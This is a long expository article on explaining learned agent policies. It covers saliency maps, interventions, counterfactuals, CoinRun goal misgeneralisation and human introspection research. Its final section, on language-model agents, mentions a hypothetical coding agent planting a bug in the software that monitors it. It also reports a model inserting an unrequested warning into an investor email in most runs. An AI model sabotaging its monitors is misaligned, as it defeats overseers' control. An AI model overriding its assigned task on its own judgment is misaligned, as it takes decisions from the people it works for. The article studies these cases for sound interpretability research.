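# Explanations of learned policies given after the fact: causal understanding or post-hoc narration

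## What a learned policy is and what it takes to explain one

In machine learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into actions. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that browses the web and runs commands on a computer. Programmers who write a policy by hand can usually give their reasons for it. A learned policy comes from training instead, so anyone who wants to know why it works has to construct an explanation afterwards. This retrospective explanation may identify what actually produced the behaviour. If it only fits what people saw, it is post-hoc narration, or rationalisation, even if it reads well.

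The usual way to train an agent to act is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward comes back. Training adjusts the policy so that the sum of rewards over time, the return, grows. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a review of more than 250 papers, sets out the standard formalism: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. A policy π can be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s.

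One common algorithm, Q-learning, shows how little of a reason training leaves behind. It keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the estimate for turning left at some junction is 0.50, the turn earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and α is 0.1. The update raises the estimate to 0.50 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.55. No term in the formula represents what made left the right way to go at that junction.

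A reader can look up every entry in a small table of estimates. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and each update changes many weights that all situations share. An engineer can print every weight of the finished network and rerun its arithmetic exactly, but no labels show what the weights represent. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by training policies in a readable form, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, and Saulières calls the resulting explanations intrinsic. Post-hoc explanations come after the learning phase, for policies that nobody designed to be readable. The term refers only to timing, so a post-hoc explanation can still be true.

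### Three questions inside one "why"

Suppose an agent steers a cart through junctions. Each junction has one lamp, which is red or green and stands on the left or the right. The designers want the cart to turn left at red and right at green, and they give the agent a reward of 1 for each correct turn. In training, every red lamp stands on the left and every green lamp on the right. After training, the cart comes to a red lamp and turns left. To explain that turn, we need to know whether the agent responded to the lamp's color, its position, or both.

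The person asking may want to know whether the policy acted because of the lamp's colour, its position, or something else in the picture. The answer describes how the policy's outputs depend on its inputs, and an analyst can find it without examining the network's internals.

Someone else may want to know what the network computed between receiving the image and choosing the turn. Perhaps one group of units compares the brightness of the image's left and right halves. Two networks can behave identically but compute their turns differently, so behaviour alone can't answer this question.

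An explanation can also be historical, covering why training produced this policy when another would have earned just as much reward. It has to refer to the reward function, the situations that came up in training and the learning algorithm. The natural test is to train again with one of these changed.

A taxonomy by Milani and colleagues, which Saulières summarises, divides explanation methods in a similar but not identical way. It has one class for methods that identify influential features of a state, one for methods that trace behaviour to past experience or to components of the task, and one for descriptions of the agent's long-term behaviour. It has no separate class for explanations of the network's internal computation.

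Mistakes arise when people use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. The statement "the cart turned left because the lamp was red" may be false even though the designers rewarded left turns at red lamps. The reward is a fact about the cart's history, but it makes the statement sound almost self-evident.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose the training log covers 1,000 junctions, 500 with a red lamp on the left and 500 with a green lamp on the right. The cart turned left at 490 of the red lamps (98%) and 10 of the green ones (2%). Turning left is strongly associated with the lamp's colour, and equally with its position, because every red lamp is on the left and every green lamp is on the right. Each factor is a confound for the other, meaning that it varies with the supposed cause and could itself produce the effect. Even a million such junctions would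 not show which factor caused the turns. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence fits one explanation best or several equally well.

To tell the two apart, the analyst has to build junctions with the lamp on a side where its colour never appeared in training, and run the cart 100 times at each one.

| Lamp | Occurred in training | Left turns expected if colour decides | Left turns expected if side decides | Left turns in 100 runs |
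|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, on the left | yes | nearly all | nearly all | 98 |
| Green, on the right | yes | almost none | almost none | 2 |
| Red, on the right | no | nearly all | almost none | 6 |
| Green, on the left | no | almost none | nearly all | 95 |

This is an intervention, in which the analyst sets one factor and holds the rest fixed. Moving a red lamp from left to right cuts left turns from 98 to 6, while repainting a left-hand lamp from red to green cuts them only from 98 to 95. So position drives the turn, and the colour rule is wrong about the cause, even though it fitted the log just as well. Changing colour and side together would not have separated the two rules, because the log already contains that comparison.

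The inference holds only if the intervention changed one thing. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of agents that play Atari games, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the system. If the right-hand lamp is also in shadow, dimness may have caused the drop from 98 to 6. Atrey and colleagues also prefer to change the state of the game itself and let the game draw the new image, because editing pixels can create an image that the game would never produce, and the network's response to such an image may mean little. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive, generally rely on pixel edits.

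Interventions give rates over many runs, whereas a counterfactual concerns a single run that has already happened. At junction 37 the lamp was red and on the left, and the cart turned left. Would it have turned left if the lamp had been on the right? If the policy is stochastic, we can't tell from the rates alone. Suppose the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and turns left if the number is below the policy's probability of a left turn, which is 0.98 for a red lamp on the left and 0.06 for a red lamp on the right. If the draw at junction 37 was 0.40, the cart would have turned right. If the draw was 0.03, it would have turned left anyway. On average, out of 98 left turns at such lamps, 92 depended on the lamp's position and 6 did not. An analyst who saved the random seed can find out whether this turn did by rerunning junction 37 with the same draw and the lamp on the right.

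### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most people would accept the colour rule as an explanation of the cart's behaviour, since it matches the designers' intention and 98% of the turns in the training log. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use two terms from earlier work. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, they discuss a model with an extra component that has learned from human-written justifications to generate one for each decision. This training pushes the text towards what people find reasonable, but nothing ties it to how the model decided. They also imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's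 reasoning, a case in which a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater who could recognise the model's true process would already understand the model and need no explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and they do better at their task even though the specific words and marks are chosen at random.

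They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find one. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which task and over which inputs. "The cart turns towards the lamp" fails in 2 to 6 of every 100 runs, depending on the junction, which is good enough for most purposes. The colour rule fails almost completely on half of the possible junctions.

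Even to grade an explanation's accuracy by degree, we need to know exactly what it claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether they are sufficient for the model's output. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output depended on them. Suppose a cart turns left if the lamp is red or if the lamp is on the left. At a red lamp on the left, redness is sufficient for the turn, but repainting the lamp changes nothing, because its position is also sufficient. "Because it was red" is therefore accurate if it means that redness was sufficient, but inaccurate if it means that the turn depended on redness. Shanklin and colleagues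 argue that the choice between these readings has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

Simulatability is a practical test of understanding that measures how well an observer who has the explanation can predict what the policy will do on other inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation, a version that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, in which people see an input and an explanation and must state the model's decision without access to the model. The result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. A reader who believes the colour rule will predict the original cart correctly 98 times out of 100 at junctions like those in training, but only 6 times out of 100 at a red lamp on the right and 5 times out of 100 at a green lamp on the left. Even a perfect score at all four junctions would not establish what the network computes, since several mechanisms could produce the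 same turns.

### How people explain their own behaviour

People can also give fluent but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments and added several small ones. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

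A further experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, suggests where such reasons come from. Participants read the file of a woman applying for a job as a counsellor, in which the experimenters had independently varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and then stated how each fact had influenced their ratings. Observers who had not seen the file guessed the influences from one-line descriptions. Reports and guesses correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects and the observers' guesses 0.98. For ratings of how likeable she was, the participants' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer from shared theories about what usually causes what, and are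 correct when the theory happens to fit. They proposed a demanding standard, under which a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

They conceded that a stocking's position may have been one cause among several, so shoppers who named another could have been partly right, and that some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the study asked about the causes of a decision process, while introspection, if it reveals anything, reveals the process itself.

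The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size and nearby traffic, and then stated how much weight they had given to each. The researchers compared these stated weights with weights estimated by fitting statistical models to the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, where decision scientists had predicted 0.44. It was 0.57 for choices between films. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned money for accuracy, estimated the weights clearly less well than the participant did, so these reports pass the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set. The two bodies of evidence may not conflict, because a home's size is shown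 on the screen and is an obvious thing to care about, whereas hardly anyone would think that a stocking's position on a table had affected their choice.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, caught individual people giving reasons for choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 such trials (13%), and in only 26% by the most generous count. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues named the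 effect choice blindness.

The main critics of choice blindness doubt that participants fail to notice the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version in which 41 people each chose photographs 30 times, and eight of their choices were swapped. Participants objected immediately to 56% of the swaps. When told about the swaps afterwards and asked which pictures had been wrong, they identified 115 of the swaps they had let pass, more than four in five. Their pupils had also widened at swapped pictures whether or not they objected. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never objected, eight said that they had gone along and given reasons for the picture in front of them. This still matters for the study of explanations, because they may have noticed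 the swaps and yet easily gave reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

Hindsight bias affects people who explain events as well as people who explain themselves. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) asked people to judge how likely an event's possible outcomes had been. One such event was an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. The forum essay *Hindsight bias* describes the design, but credits the experiment to another 1975 paper, by Fischhoff and Beyth. Five groups of students read the same background. Four were also told how the conflict had supposedly ended, with a different ending for each group, and the fifth was told no ending. Being told an outcome made it seem more likely to have happened, whether or not it was true, and changed which facts in the description seemed relevant. The judges were largely unaware of either effect.

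What looks like hindsight bias could be sensible learning, since an outcome is evidence. Fischhoff's retrospective chapter, also titled *Hindsight bias*, presents the experimental tasks as a way to separate the two. A more serious worry is whether the 1975 work replicates. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants in its first study, and two failed ones. Other researchers have since reported hindsight bias in many settings, so the general effect does not depend on the original experiment alone, but that experiment is weaker support than its fame suggests.

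### What carries over to the analysis of a machine

Someone who explains a policy is in the same position as the observers in the counsellor experiment, who reproduced the participants' reasons from general knowledge alone, without having read the file. If someone who had read only the game's rules and reward function would have given the same explanation, its agreement with intuition is no evidence that it is right. For example, anyone who knew what the cart's designers rewarded would have guessed the colour rule. Atrey and colleagues describe observers of game-playing agents as reasoning backwards from the behaviour to what the network might have represented to produce it, and general knowledge can easily fill the gaps in that kind of reasoning.

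Hindsight is a likely hazard too, though Fischhoff's experiments concerned history, not software. People mostly ask for explanations of policies that succeeded. An analyst who knows that a run ended in a win will tend to see the earlier moves as steps towards it, even those that contributed nothing. Withholding the result until the analyst has judged the moves would remove this influence.

The findings on introspection transfer much less directly. They concern people's access to their own minds, and an analyst never had such access to a network. A game-playing policy doesn't produce explanations of itself. Language models do produce explanations of their own answers, but finding out whether these reflect anything inside the model requires experiments on models, not an analogy with the stocking study.

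An engineer studying a policy can also run experiments that Nisbett and Wilson could not. They had to compare groups of people, because someone who has already chosen a pair of stockings can't make that choice for the first time again. An engineer can copy a policy, restore the exact state in which it acted, change one detail, such as the position of a lamp, and run it again a hundred times. The engineer can also read or overwrite the activity inside the network as it runs. These advantages are smaller when the agent works on live websites or in a physical plant, because its surroundings don't return to their earlier state.

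## Stating the explanation so that it can fail, then changing the environment

Many explanations of game-playing agents start from a saliency map. For the cart at its junctions, such a map would highlight the lamp whether the cart responded to the lamp's colour or to its position, so the map can't show which explanation is right. To find out, the analyst still has to move or repaint the lamp.

### How a saliency map is made

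An agent that plays Atari games receives screen images, and its network computes one number, called a logit, for each possible action. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a perturbation map by blurring a small patch of the current image and running the network again. The score for a patch centred on pixel (i, j) is

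S(i, j) = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

where I is the original image, I′ is the image with the patch blurred, and ℓ is the list of logits. A program repeats this at every fifth pixel and paints high scores in a bright colour. Greydanus and colleagues blur the patch because covering it with a grey square would add edges and a colour to which the network might react.

Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 2 and 0. The score is ½ (1² + 1² + 0²) = 1, and the most probable action changes from up to down. If blurring the opponent's paddle raised all three logits by 1, the score would be higher, at 1.5, but the action probabilities would not change. A bright patch therefore shows that the logits changed, but not which action became more probable or whether the agent would have acted differently.

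A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, gives each pixel the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is the rate at which the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. This is quick to compute, but Greydanus and colleagues point out that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to make it less realistic. To make an object map, a program finds each object by matching the screen against stored templates, paints over the whole object in the background colour, and records how the network's estimates of future reward change.

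### From the map to a story

One of the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the built-in opponent at Pong, a simple tennis game, more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. From watching the games, the researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But as the ball approached, almost nothing on the map was bright except the agent's paddle. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by carrying out a precise series of actions, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent.

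The map supports only part of this explanation. Blurring the ball in one frame barely changed the logits, but this network has a memory, so it could have been using the ball's position from earlier frames. A better test would be to make the opponent play differently and see whether the agent keeps making the same moves.

Saliency maps can pick out a real cause. In another experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added pixels at the top of the screen to encode the move an expert agent would probably make. They trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same pixels. Nobody could tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the cause, whereas an observer normally has to decide what a bright region means.

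In a 2020 survey of how often people check such interpretations, Atrey and colleagues screened 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 proposed an explanation, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. None of the 21 claims based on gradient maps had such evidence. The sample is small, and eight of the claims come from one paper, by Greydanus and colleagues.

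Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game, noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy, or that a driving agent celebrates early when close to its target. Two of the three exceptions came from Annasamy and Sycara. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet beside the route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and carried on as it had in training.

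### Wording the claim and choosing the change

Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims: concept set X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B. For the cart, the claim might be that the lamp is salient, so the agent has learned to tell which side the lamp is on, resulting in turns towards it. The colour rule has the same X and, at every junction in training, the same B. Only R differs, so a useful test must change something that matters under one R but not the other.

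They also classify interventions by what they change. A distortion, such as faint noise added to the image, alters pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the state of the game but keeps the concept that the claim is about. For example, mirroring the screen moves a gap in a wall to the other side, but it is still a gap. A fat-hand intervention alters the concept too, as when teleporting the player changes its distance from every enemy. The class depends on the claim, so a change that is semantics-preserving for a claim about walls may be fat-hand for a claim about enemies.

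Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers directly set every part of a game's state. They tested three explanations they had formed by watching agents play with saliency maps displayed.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel is bright on saliency maps, so people say that the agent has learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this explanation by sliding the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact. If it were right, the tunnel should have stayed about as bright as before. Instead, the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The tunnel was dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right, and mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not preserve the saliency pattern either.

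This undermines the reading of the map more than the claim that the agent aims at tunnels. The researchers measured the map's brightness, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim at tunnels on both sides even if its logits reacted more strongly to one side. Counting how often the ball enters a relocated tunnel would test the aiming directly.

**The score in Amidar.** Amidar is a game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged across 50 runs, these changes reduced the agent's reward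 by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed.

For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so brightness accounts for less than 8% of the variation in reward even in the strongest case. The paper's main text calls all but one of the correlations insignificant, while its appendix gives significant p-values for three of the four, but all four are weak. The map correctly showed that the score affected the policy, but it looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. The lost reward is consistent with the agent using the score as a guide, but also with a network that plays badly whenever an unfamiliar number appears.

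In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter in the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and then moved enemies closer to the player or farther away. Their main analysis, which uses object maps, finds little connection between distance and brightness in either case. In the perturbation maps in their appendix, however, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer during normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers set the distance themselves, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was statistically significant. Something else that varies with distance in normal play, such as the part of the board where enemies tend to approach, could have produced the original pattern. The agent may still have been avoiding enemies,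 but brightness did not measure how close they were.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations and can't establish them.

### CoinRun: explanations that agree on every training level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers built to test how well agents cope with new levels. As *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the agent starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles in between kill the agent on contact, and only the coin gives a reward.

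Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels until they reliably reached the coin. This behaviour could be explained by the agent going to the coin or by it going to the right-hand end of the level. More training of the same kind could never distinguish the two explanations, as with the lamp's colour and position.

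So the researchers built levels with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end. An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by chance, so they also estimated how often the agents would hit an invisible coin. The trained agents hit the visible coin more often than this estimate, which could mean that the coin influenced them slightly. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that retrained a standard agent, suggests that a small advantage like this may come only from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

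"It goes to the end" could still mean either that the agent heads for the wall at the end of the level or that it simply moves right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish the two.

| Level | If it goes to the coin | If it goes to the wall | If it moves right | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall, as in training | reaches the coin | reaches the coin | reaches the coin | reached the coin |
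| Coin in a random place | reaches the coin | runs to the wall | runs to the wall | usually ran to the wall |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | reaches the coin | stops at the wall or returns to it | passes through | passed through all 114 times |

The agent's network also includes a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the part that chooses actions. On 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent kept going. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues also made gradient maps of the critic, which highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that the maps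 alone don't rule out the coin having some effect.

They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation: in a new environment, the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, it no longer does anything sensible. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the path τ that an agent takes. The first, p_agt(τ), is averaged over the rewards the agent might be pursuing, and the second, p_dev(τ), over arbitrary rules it might be following. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world with constructed paths, the probability that the behaviour was goal-directed was 0.9999 for walking to the goal's former location and 0.07 for wandering aimlessly. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in CoinRun the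 evidence of competence is that the agent still gets past the obstacles.

The "goal" here is a summary of behaviour across situations, and does not imply that the network represents a goal. Such summaries can still be surprising. In a maze experiment by the same researchers, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

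Changing the training levels supports the explanation that the coin's fixed position caused the failure. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were far more likely to go to it in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in a level.

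### Generating the situation in which the agent would act differently

The CoinRun researchers had rival explanations to choose between. An analyst who has none might start by asking for the smallest change to a situation that would make the agent act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train a network to generate an image of that altered situation. They note that some saliency methods give the same results even when the network's weights are randomised.

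The method first compresses a game frame into 16 numbers. A second network tries to predict the agent's action probabilities from those numbers, and training penalises the compression when the prediction succeeds, so that the numbers keep the scenery but lose whatever determined the action. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the program searches for an internal state close to the agent's current one that favours the desired action, then gives the generator that state's action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

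In one Space Invaders frame, the generator removed an enemy to change the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between cubes, it recoloured the cube to the upper right as already visited to make the character hop to the upper left. Other frames were impossible, such as one from Seaquest with two submarines, when the training data never contained more than one. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. The average was 4.97 for real frames, 4.00 for generated frames, and 1.93 for frames from a stripped-down version of the method.

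A realistic frame can still be a false counterfactual, but we can check by showing it to the agent and seeing what it does. Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, did this with three Pac-Man agents and two Space Invaders agents in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023). Frames from Olson's earlier method produced the intended action in 17% to 28% of cases. These agents have five or six actions, so choosing at random would have matched the target about 17% to 20% of the time. Frames from the new method succeeded in 46% to 70% of cases. The test may slightly understate both methods' success, because the agents normally receive four successive frames and the researchers gave them four copies of one, which removes all motion.

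The new method sorts frames by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, much as image-editing networks turn horses into zebras. Huber and colleagues give an example in which Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. A ghost on that path may deter it, or the policy may be unable to find the path. In the generated frame, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the path, which suggests that the ghost deterred it.

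That example is easy to interpret because only the ghost changed. If a pill also moved and a corridor closed in a generated frame, the analyst would have to undo the changes one at a time to see which mattered.

Another way to avoid impossible pictures is to search only situations the agent could reach by acting. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three such search methods with a version of the generator GANterfactual-RL, using a policy that moves bikes between stations in a simulated city. They counted a counterfactual as plausible if it broke no basic constraint, such as a station holding more bikes than its capacity. All the search methods' counterfactuals were plausible, compared with 82% of the generator's. The searches took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while the generator took less than a millisecond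 after about 16 hours of training.

### Disturbing the agent's actions

Changing what an agent sees can show what its policy responds to, but not which parts of the agent's behaviour make it succeed or fail. To identify those parts, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random amount to the policy's chosen action at every step and record the total reward at the end of the episode.

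They use many such episodes to learn a causal model with two variables. Y is the total reward, and Z is a single number calculated from all the states and actions in the episode. In the model, Y equals αZ plus a constant and some noise. Training adjusts the formula for Z until the causal model responds to disturbances in nearly the same way as the full system, a property called interventional consistency. If a certain push on a motor lowers the reward by 3 on average, the corresponding change in Z should also lower Y by 3. Because Z is a sum of separate contributions from each state and action variable at each moment, a researcher can plot the contributions and see which ones raise or lower the reward.

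Kekić and colleagues applied this to policies that swing a pendulum upright. One policy received more reward when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise, even though the task is symmetrical. Because the starting positions were random, comparing average rewards from the two sides was a fair test, and it confirmed the bias. For another policy, more negative torque near the end would help, according to the model. In recordings, this policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction after reaching the top.

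The researchers also studied a simulated robot that plays table tennis. The model associated low reward with swinging forward too early, with balls heading for the outer edge of the table, and with balls that bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with these associations: more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side. The evidence about the balls is weaker than the evidence about the arm, because the researchers disturbed only the robot's actions and relied on natural variation in the balls.

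Kekić and colleagues prove that if a two-variable model fits exactly, no other does, except versions that rescale Z or add a constant to it. This would solve the identifiability problem, but the proof covers only systems in which noise and disturbances add to the variables, and a real policy may have no exact fit. Policies that work from images would also need an extra step to turn the images into suitable variables.

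### When the changed environment is itself the problem

If a policy fails after the environment is changed, it may have depended on what changed. But it may also have failed because the new situation was unlike anything in training, and networks can respond erratically to unfamiliar inputs.

In Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents rely on this paddle to locate the ball, and that they play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently. Yet *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as having importance maps that highlight the ball and both paddles, as if they were following the whole game. The paper includes a variation of Pong in which the opponent stands still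 after returning the ball.

A lower score after a change could mean that the game has become harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make games easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road. They also asked people (the paper says 128 in one place and 134 in another) to play 15 games and one variation of each. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, fell slightly in one and fell more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. Among agents that learn from pixels, IMPALA's performance held up best, but it still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games.

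The human players' results make it unlikely that the agents' performance fell because the changed games were harder, but they don't rule out unfamiliarity. A person who has never seen stopped cars in Freeway has seen them elsewhere, while the network has not. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but they still did much worse after most gameplay changes, so strange-looking images can't be the whole problem. However, a list in which no car ever moves is also unfamiliar to such an agent.

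The CoinRun result is more convincing because the explanation predicted what the agent would do, not just that it would fail. The agent cleared the obstacles and ran past the coin. If it had fallen into the first pit, the test would have shown nothing about coins. Similarly, if a Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle, freezing that paddle should make the agent miss by moving to where the ball would be if the opponent were still following it.

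It also helps to make a second change that is just as unfamiliar but should not matter if the explanation is right, such as recolouring the opponent's paddle in Pong. If recolouring the paddle hurts performance as much as freezing it, unfamiliarity is the more likely cause.

### Whether practice has improved since 2020

Testing an explanation is much easier now than when Atrey and colleagues did their survey. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari games, and a year later Blüml and colleagues reported more than 224 variations on over 33 games. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found few methods for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents. The software library that Gajcin and colleagues released in 2026 includes four such methods.

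It is less clear whether researchers routinely test their explanations. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 count of claims. Saulières's review, which covers papers up to 2024, classifies methods by what they explain and how, but not by whether anyone tested the explanations. It still describes counterfactual methods as under-represented. Several newer papers do report checks of their own results. For example, Huber and colleagues showed their generated frames to the agent, and Kekić and colleagues compared their model with the balls that the robot missed. But people who develop explanation methods have more reason than most to run such checks, so their papers are a poor guide to how everyone else uses saliency maps.

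## Working out why a language-model agent acted as it did

An agent built on a language model often leaves more evidence than a game-playing agent. The transcript usually contains the agent's actions and a chain of thought, which is text the model writes before it acts. A sentence in that text often sounds like a motive.

*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the software that monitors the agent. The agent may be working against its overseers, or it may have misread the task or made an ordinary mistake, and each of these would call for a different response. A motive, like the "goal" of the CoinRun agent, summarises what the behaviour depends on, and it need not be a feeling or a conscious intention. A claim about motive therefore predicts which changes to the situation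 would change the action.

### From transcripts to rival motives

Singh and colleagues start by reading many transcripts and listing the motives that could explain an agent's action. They then edit the agent's prompt or surroundings so that different motives would lead to different behaviour. Finally, they look for agreement between methods that are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

One of their cases involved Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which was asked to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the researchers replaced the review with harmless content.

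The transcripts suggested several motives: an ethical objection to the surveillance, a legal duty to disclose it, and a wish to protect the investors or the company. They also included references to people rarely checking the logs of this automated workflow, which could make the model less willing to leave the decision to someone else. The researchers made a separate edit for each of these.

| Change | Runs with a warning |
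|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product monitors vehicles, not people | 35% |
| The prompt no longer mentions the automated workflow | 51% |
| The review rules out any financial risk to investors | 54% |
| The review describes the operations as lawful | 56% |
| An added sentence warns that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
| Several motives removed together | about 3% |

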